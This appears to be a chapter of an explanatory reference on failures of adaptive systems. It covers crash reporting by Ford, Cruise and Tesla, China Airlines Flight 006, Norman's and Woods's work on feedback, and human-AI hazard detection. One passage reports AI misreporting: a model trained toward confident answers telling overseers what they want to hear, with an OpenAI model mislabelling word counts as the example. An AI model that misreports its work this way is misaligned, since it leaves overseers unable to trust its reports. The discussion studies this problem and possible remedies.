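The BlueCruise computer recorded nothing of the San Antonio crash. Ford suggested that the computer had lost power, but police footage showed the car's hazard lights still flashing. In the Philadelphia crash, the computer saved only the last two seconds. Other modules in the cars supplied some of the missing data, but investigators needed Ford's help to read it and establish that BlueCruise was on. No federal rule required Ford to record any of this data.

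A company can fail to report a crash without concealing anything, because it may not know the crash happened. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB contacted the company. The cars sent Ford data about their driving, but this did not include whether an airbag had gone off. In Philadelphia the car automatically called the emergency services, but the crash data Ford received did not show whether BlueCruise was active. Ford notified NHTSA after it learned of the crashes, as the rules required.

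According to Skores, in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, Ford pointed out that the investigation found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which was mostly about the design. The journalist David Shepardson reported that NHTSA had three pending investigations of BlueCruise.

### What Cruise left out

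Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had detailed data about its most serious crash within hours. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Cruise met federal and state officials the next day. More than 100 employees, some of them senior, already knew about the dragging, according to a review the company later commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The staff at the meetings planned to let a video show what had happened, but connection problems disrupted the video, and they did not describe the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA did not mention the dragging either.

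California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine.

The Quinn Emanuel review blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find that staff had set out to deceive the officials at the meetings, though the reviewers were the company's own lawyers and so not fully independent. The usual explanations for why individuals stay silent only partly fit this case. The employees had no reason to doubt that the dragging had happened, and a clear statement would certainly have had an effect, but with so many people informed, each may have assumed that someone else would tell the regulator.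 Better sensors or a longer recording would not have helped, because the company already had the information the officials needed.

### What Tesla withheld from the public

In October 2025, two Tesla Model 3s stopped in live motorway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them, and both Tesla drivers died. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes how the news site Electrek matched the crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. Both reports listed a driver-assistance system as verified to be engaged and the car's speed as 0 mph.

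Tesla had blacked out the account of the crash, the software version, and the field on the system's operating area as confidential business information. The regulator had received the reports, so this differs from what Cruise did. But readers of the public versions cannot tell whether the system stopped the cars or the driver braked or fell ill.

A company may have a fair claim to keep some technical details from its competitors, but withholding the software version is harder to justify. Carmakers change their systems through updates, so an outside researcher who doesn't know the version can't tell whether two crashes involved the same software or whether crashes became more common after an update. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, can make these comparisons, but outsiders can't check whether it has made them.

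### Reporting duties and their gaps

In the United States, the main duty to report crashes comes from an order that NHTSA issued in 2021. For driver-assistance systems like BlueCruise, it applies if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. When the Ford crashes happened, a reportable crash also had to involve a death, a trip to hospital, a deployed airbag, a towed vehicle or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. The company had one day to report the most serious crashes. Since 16 June 2025, it has had until the fifth day to report every reportable crash.

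The time allowed for reporting starts when the company learns of the crash, so a company with no means of detecting crashes can comply and still report very few. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 reports, about 85 per cent of the total. Ford filed 35, and nine other companies filed fewer than ten each. Tesla learned of the crash from the car itself in 83 per cent of its reports, while Ford did so in at most two. Differences in the systems and in how much people use them may explain some of the gap, but the NTSB thinks it is too large to be explained by these differences alone and that many crashes go unreported.

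Ranking carmakers by these figures would repeat the mistake of ranking Edmondson's hospital units by their recorded errors. The order also does not require companies to report the miles driven with the automation on, which the NTSB had recommended collecting in 2017. Without that mileage, even a complete count of crashes would not give a crash rate.

US rules do not require event data recorders, which store a car's speed and similar measurements around a crash, to record whether an automation system such as BlueCruise was on. In 2024 NHTSA extended the required recording from 5 to 20 seconds but did not add this requirement. It planned to consider adding it, then dropped the plan in 2025.

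The European Union requires more recording. Since July 2024, every new passenger car must have a recorder that stores the state of its safety and accident-avoidance systems. The NTSB notes that the rule does not name partial automation but would in effect cover it, because the recorded systems include functions such as automatic steering. However, the recorder keeps its data in the car, so Ford would not have learned of either crash through this rule alone.

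Manufacturers also have to report to European authorities. UN Regulation 171, under which the Netherlands approved Tesla's "FSD Supervised" system in April 2026, requires them to notify the approval authority of safety-critical events and to report regularly on how the system performs. These reports are not necessarily published. According to Popa, the Dutch regulator sealed its own safety review of the system at Tesla's request, with an EU-wide vote expected in October. The EU's AI Act has a separate duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but the main rules for those systems do not apply yet, and the Act largely excludes cars approved under EU vehicle law.

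The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require new cars with partial automation to record the automation's status, alerts and faults, and to notify the manufacturer automatically after a reportable crash. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and it has classed the response to its 2017 recommendations on recording as unacceptable. Automatic notification would also raise a privacy question. Ford's cars sent their driving data only with the owner's consent, and if owners could refuse crash notification too, some crashes would still go unreported.

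## How failures of adaptive systems compare with those of people and organisations

Overload, normalisation and non-reporting can build on one another within minutes. On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 with 274 people on board, was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost thrust. The autopilot kept the wings roughly level for almost three minutes. Then the aircraft rolled over and fell 31,500 feet before the crew regained control. Two people suffered serious injuries, and parts of the tail broke off.

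### How the autopilot hid the problem

With less thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll that way. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not move the rudder. It could only use panels on the wings to roll the aircraft to the left, and for this it could turn the control wheel by no more than about 23 degrees. The flight recorder data in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) show how it used up this range:

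| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (the limit) | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

The engine had failed to respond to its throttle at 10:11:10, and it went out about a minute and a half later. The wheel angle then nearly tripled in half a minute, while the bank hardly changed. From 10:13:43 the autopilot was saturated, and the same wheel angle had less and less effect because the aircraft was slowing.

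The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed. Until about 10:14, his attitude display showed the wings level or banked very slightly to the left, and the heading had changed by only about 4 degrees. The control wheel was turning, but he did not regularly check it. At 10:14:50 he switched off the autopilot to lower the nose faster, apparently unaware of how steeply the aircraft was banked. The wheel returned to the centre within about four seconds, which removed the remaining correction. Ten seconds after he took over, the wheel was turned 59 degrees in the wrong direction, to the right.

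The aircraft then entered cloud. The pilots saw their attitude displays rotate and concluded that the displays had failed, although all three showed the same attitude. The NTSB found no evidence of a failure and thought the pilots had become disoriented.

On Flight 006, the autopilot had run out of control authority, but the crew could still have used the rudder to balance the loss of an outer engine. Boeing instructed pilots in its training manual to apply rudder until the wheel was roughly centred, but the crew didn't know that the autopilot needed this help. The X-15's tail, by contrast, was already moving as fast as it could when the aircraft broke up.

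This was clearly overload. It was also silent non-reporting, because the autopilot gave no warning that its correction was growing or had reached its limit. Normalisation fits less closely, because the autopilot did not learn. Its target of level wings never changed, and it stored nothing from one correction to the next. But it did make an abnormal flight look normal to the people supervising it.

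The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, and that his over-reliance on the autopilot contributed. The same engine had lost thrust at high altitude on two flights in the previous four days, and both crews had restarted it at a lower altitude, so the fault was manageable. But the NTSB also acknowledged that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. It is a little harsh to blame the captain for missing what the autopilot was masking, even if his training should have led him to expect it.

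### Norman's argument for feedback

The psychologist Donald Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, drew a different lesson from the accident. He thought the autopilot gave the crew too little feedback, and that taking automation away was not the only remedy. He imagined the captain handing the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. As the first officer turned the wheel further and further, he would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would have learned of the problem well before the limit.

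Norman supports this with a fuel leak that a crew reported in 1987. The autopilot had been compensating for the growing imbalance between the wings. The flight engineer mentioned an odd fuel reading, although he didn't know the cause. This prompted the captain to look around the cockpit, where he saw that the wheel was turned to the right. When the crew switched off the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll.

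In both cases the wheel's position was in plain view. Norman took part in an informal re-run of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, and the flight engineer there also failed to notice the wheel's position, even though he had read the report of the original incident. This was a single trial, but it suggests that designers can't assume a crew has noticed something because it is visible.

Another of Norman's cases makes the thought experiment less convincing. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer made the required calls during the approach and got no reply. This didn't seem strange to him, because the captain, who was also president of the airline and had just hired him, hardly ever replied. The captain often flew low as well. Norman uses the crash to show that poor feedback can cause an accident without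 any automation. But it also shows that a human colleague doesn't always give feedback, and that people can come to treat its absence as normal. In a simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

Norman thinks designers leave feedback out partly because the automation can do its job without it. An autopilot that holds the wings level meets its specification even if nobody knows how much it is correcting. He thinks any competent programmer could write a warning for one particular problem, such as a growing wheel angle, but that the general problem is harder because the software would have to identify which changes matter and report them without becoming a nuisance.

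A warning for Flight 006 could have been very simple. If u is the current correction and u_max is the limit, the share of control remaining is

m = 1 − |u|/u_max.

This was about 69 per cent at 10:12:30 and 13 per cent at 10:13:10. An alert at 25 per cent would have come at least 33 seconds before saturation and 100 seconds before the captain switched off the autopilot. Gusts might also trigger it, so the designers would probably add a short delay, which would use up some of those 33 seconds.

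Norman later applied his argument to cars, and warned that automation is most dangerous when it does almost everything, because the people supervising it become complacent. The behaviour of the Ford drivers who looked away from the road in 2024 is consistent with this warning. Feedback would help such drivers only if the car detected its own limit. Ford's cruise control was designed to ignore stationary vehicles at high speed, so it had no growing effort to report as the car approached one.

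### Woods and Branlat's patterns

In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, Woods and Branlat identify three basic patterns of failure: decompensation, working at cross-purposes and getting stuck in outdated behaviour. Their examples come from urban firefighting and crisis management, where the adaptive system consists mostly of people.

In decompensation, a system compensates for growing disturbances until it exhausts its capacity to adapt, then collapses suddenly. Flight 006 is a clear example. The pattern covers most of what this reference calls overload. Overload often comes as a surprise because performance remains good while the remaining capacity shrinks, so someone who monitors only performance sees nothing wrong until that capacity is gone.

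Parts of a system work at cross-purposes when each does something sensible for its own task but the system as a whole does worse. During the 2025 blackout in San Francisco, each robotaxi waited cautiously for an answer, and together they blocked roads. On Flight 006, the autopilot's roll to the left made the aircraft slip sideways, which increased drag while the captain was trying to regain speed.

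None of the three failures in this reference covers cross-purposes, which can occur when nobody is overloaded, no baseline has moved and everyone is well informed. The omission matters because the label affects which remedy people look for. Calling the blackout overload draws attention to the number of remote agents, and calling it cross-purposes, to the rule that made a vehicle wait in the road.

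A system stuck in outdated behaviour relies too much on what worked before. Among people, this overlaps with normalisation, as in NASA's repeated waivers for the shuttle's seals. In monitoring software, the two are opposites. The water-treatment detectors were stuck because their fixed baselines no longer fitted the plant, whereas a detector that comes to treat a fault as normal adapts too readily. Updating more often corrects the first problem but worsens the second, so an engineer needs to know which one a monitor has.

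The three patterns also do not treat a system's silent failure to report as a separate kind of failure. FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled because of a programming error, not because it exhausted its capacity to adapt, conflicted with another part or kept using an old strategy.

Woods's later work gives more attention to silent automation. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a re-analysis by Rayo and others of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. They found that one automated system can obscure another's misbehaviour, and that compensating for it can put the aircraft in an unusual state that is harder to recover from. The crew may not see changes in the automation's configuration, and may get control back late and abruptly. All of this could describe Flight 006, except that its underlying fault was in an engine. The study covered flights on which something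 had gone wrong, so it can't show how often automation compensates without causing trouble.

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* raises the possibility that such cockpit problems are coordination breakdowns between operators and automation, rather than human error or over-automation. This seems to describe Flight 006 better than either alternative. The autopilot's wheel angle revealed the growing imbalance, which the captain needed to know about, and the captain could move the rudder, which the autopilot could not.

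### The three failures in people and machines

The table compares the causes and remedies. The last row gives the remedy that seems most likely to work for both.

| | Overload | Normalisation | Silent non-reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause in people | Too many tasks for the time and attention available | A group reinterprets a warning after repeated success | Fear, futility, rank or doubt, or a failure to notice |
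| Cause in machines | A physical limit or a full queue | An update rule moves the baseline towards a fault | A missing sensor, a stalled program or a message sent to the wrong place |
| First warning sign | Slower answers or larger corrections | A growing distance from the original standard | Fewer reports than the conditions would lead one to expect |
| What restores performance | Less demand or more capacity, and rest for people | Inspection and a return to a justified standard | A working channel to someone who will act |
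| Remedy that carries over | Act while some margin remains | Compare with the original standard as well as the latest one | Test whether a report gets through |

Overload is the failure most similar in people and machines. A queue grows at the same rate whether a person or a computer serves it, if both take equally long over each request. Woods recommends that designers of human and software teams monitor how much room for manoeuvre remains and adapt before it runs out. This would apply to both the autopilot's wheel angle and the waiting time on an emergency hotline.

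People and machines differ more in how they recover. A person may stay tired after the demand has fallen, whereas an actuator works normally as soon as its commands return to within its range. But the controller behind the actuator may not recover so quickly. The X-15's gain stayed too high after the spin that had raised it. People can also drop unimportant tasks without being told to, while a machine can do so only if someone has programmed the priorities.

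### Shared interpretation and update rules

Normalisation looks similar in adaptive systems and organisations, because each small change becomes the reference for the next. But the process Vaughan described depends on a group's shared interpretation of evidence. NASA's engineers and managers discussed the damaged seals, gave reasons for accepting them and recorded their decisions. A monitor with a moving baseline calculates a new average without any such discussion, reasons or record of a decision.

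The monitor is therefore much easier to predict. An engineer who knows the update rate, the alarm limit and the noise can calculate which drifts the monitor will absorb, but nobody can make that calculation for a group of managers. The monitor is also easier to correct, since an engineer can restore last year's baseline in seconds. An organisation can restore a written rule just as quickly, but its staff may not change what they do, as the Washington Metro found when it issued new instructions for testing track circuits.

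People have the advantage in other respects. A newcomer can ask why a group tolerates a warning and may find the reasons weak. People can also consider consequences, so an engineer who saw a bearing glowing red would stop the machine even if it had heated up gradually. A monitor that tracks only the average temperature will adjust to the change and give no alarm if the rise is slow enough.

Keeping a copy of the original standard helps with both software and organisations. Software can be compared against a copy that its update rule cannot alter. People in an organisation can waive the standard, as NASA did, so a copy protects only if someone has the authority to enforce it. Software is closer to an organisation in this respect when a person must approve a reset of the monitor's baseline, because that person can accept the fault as normal.

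### Silence with and without a motive

People often stay silent about safety problems because they are afraid or think speaking up is futile. Legal protection and visible action on earlier reports may weaken these motives. FirstEnergy's alarm processor went silent because of a software fault, so it needed a repair to its code and an independent test of its output.

The remedy in the table therefore applies only partly to organisations. An artificial alarm can show that an alarm program works, and a company could likewise send a practice report through its safety office to see whether anyone responds. But this would not show whether a frightened employee would use the office, because the person sending a practice report has nothing to lose.

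A language model falls somewhere between the employee and the alarm processor. If its training rewards a confident answer more than an honest admission, it may behave, even without any fear, like an employee who tells a manager what the manager wants to hear. OpenAI's model did something similar when it mislabelled the word counts in its letter.

Some remedies for human silence therefore have close equivalents for models. Confession training resembles a no-fault reporting scheme. Permission to abstain helped the agents that Dip and colleagues tested, provided they also received a warning.

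Failures of adaptive systems resemble those of people and organisations only in part. An agent can't report a tool failure that leaves no sign, whatever its incentives. Researchers can also run the same model thousands of times with and without a warning, which they can't do with an employee. This lets them find out when a model fails to report a problem without settling whether it has anything like a motive.

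### Does accident research carry over to AI?

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is not so novel that people must reinvent safety from scratch. The title refers to the area under the curve, a common score for a model's accuracy. In the paper's view, safety depends on how technology, people and organisations interact, and accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. High test scores are necessary, but they therefore don't establish that a model will be safe in use.

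In one example, software that allocated care to high-risk patients used the past cost of a patient's healthcare to measure how ill the patient was. In the United States, Black patients spend far less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the software underestimated their needs. The developers had been concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would cause it. Testing how accurately the software predicted costs would not have exposed the problem.

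They also describe how Boeing justified a new subsystem on the 737 MAX by arguing to regulators that its successful use on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the MAX version differed in important ways. This is close to Woods and Branlat's third pattern, in which a system keeps relying on past success after the conditions that produced it have changed. An AI company could make the same mistake by relying on a model's good record in one setting to justify using it in another.

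Kroll and colleagues make a good case for studying the organisations that build and run AI. But they define an AI system so broadly, including review processes, incentives and cultural beliefs, that organisational research applies almost automatically. This doesn't show that the model inside the system fails as a person would. Their examples also come from known failures, so they are open to the same objection about hindsight as other research on disasters.

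Their argument is most useful for explaining the choices people make about machines. Vaughan's research may help explain why managers chose a fast update rate after months of complaints about false alarms, and why nobody reconsidered that choice later, though it can't predict what a moving average will do.

### Can machines catch what people miss?

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an imperfect AI could catch hazards that a person misses, because people and machines have different weaknesses. A language model does not get tired or develop tunnel vision in an emergency, and Radpour claims that it does not normalise deviations after months of routine work.

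The paper is a response to LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models recognise dangers in scientific laboratories. Its creators concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy there, since none exceeded 70 per cent accuracy in identifying hazards. Radpour objects that they tested the models alone. Suppose a person detects a fraction h of hazards and an AI detects a fraction a. If their misses are independent, the share that both miss is

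(1 − h)(1 − a).

If a person detects 80 per cent of hazards, an AI detects 70 per cent, and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent, of the hazards. The person alone would miss 20 per cent. For a tired person who detects only half of the hazards, the AI would reduce the misses from 50 to 15 per cent.

These figures are projections, and they depend heavily on independence. With the same two accuracies, the share that both miss could be anything from zero to 20 per cent. It will be high if the same hazards are difficult for both. In a made-up example, 80 of 100 hazards are easy and 20 are hard:

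| Hazards | Number | Person misses | AI misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 4 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Hard | 20 | 16 | 18 | 14.4 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 30 | 15 |

The person and the AI are each as accurate overall as in Radpour's example, and their misses are independent within each group of hazards. But together they miss 15 hazards instead of 6, so the AI prevents only 5 misses instead of 14. A build-up of static electricity might be one of the hard hazards, because neither a person nor a camera can see it.

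People and machines may also rely on the same source of information. At Milford Haven, the false valve reading could have misled an AI as well as the operators. In their re-analysis, Rayo and others found that hidden connections between automated systems can make a backup fail together with the equipment it backs up. FirstEnergy's backup server failed in much this way after the stalled alarm program moved to it.

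Deference is another shared cause. Radpour acknowledges that the most dangerous situation is when people uncritically accept wrong AI outputs. People may also look less carefully because the AI is looking too, as they did with automated engine monitoring in the experiments that Gawron cites. If the person in Radpour's example caught only 40 per cent of hazards instead of 80, the pair would miss 18 per cent even with independent errors, hardly fewer than the 20 per cent the person would miss alone. If the person finished their own check before seeing the AI's answer, they couldn't copy it, but they might still hurry if they knew a second check would follow.

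Adaptive systems can normalise deviations, as people and organisations do. A monitor with a moving baseline can come to treat a fault as normal during months of routine operation. If developers retrain a model on past decisions by laboratory staff, it could also learn to accept a shortcut that the staff had stopped questioning, and would then miss the hazard for the same reason they did. A model with fixed settings that assesses each hazard afresh may avoid this problem.

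Radpour also treats a false alarm as mere "operational friction" and a missed hazard as a catastrophe. This is reasonable for a single warning, but not for thousands. An AI that often gives people unnecessary warnings may lead them to treat real ones as routine, as the Washington Metro's staff did, and its correct warnings will then prevent little harm.

Some evidence suggests that the combination can work. Radpour cites clinical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 per cent. This is more persuasive than the projections because clinicians used the AI, so the result includes any harm from clinicians deferring to it. But diagnosis differs from watching for a rare danger, since a doctor expects every patient to have something that needs explaining.

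Radpour recommends measuring how often people and AI miss the same hazards and whether people act on the AI's advice. Researchers could give the same 100 hazards to people alone, to the AI alone and to people using the AI. That would usually be enough to distinguish a shared miss rate of 6 per cent from one of 15 per cent. Some of the hazards should involve a faulty sensor or an incomplete record that affects both the people and the AI, because a test with perfect information would leave out an important cause of shared misses.
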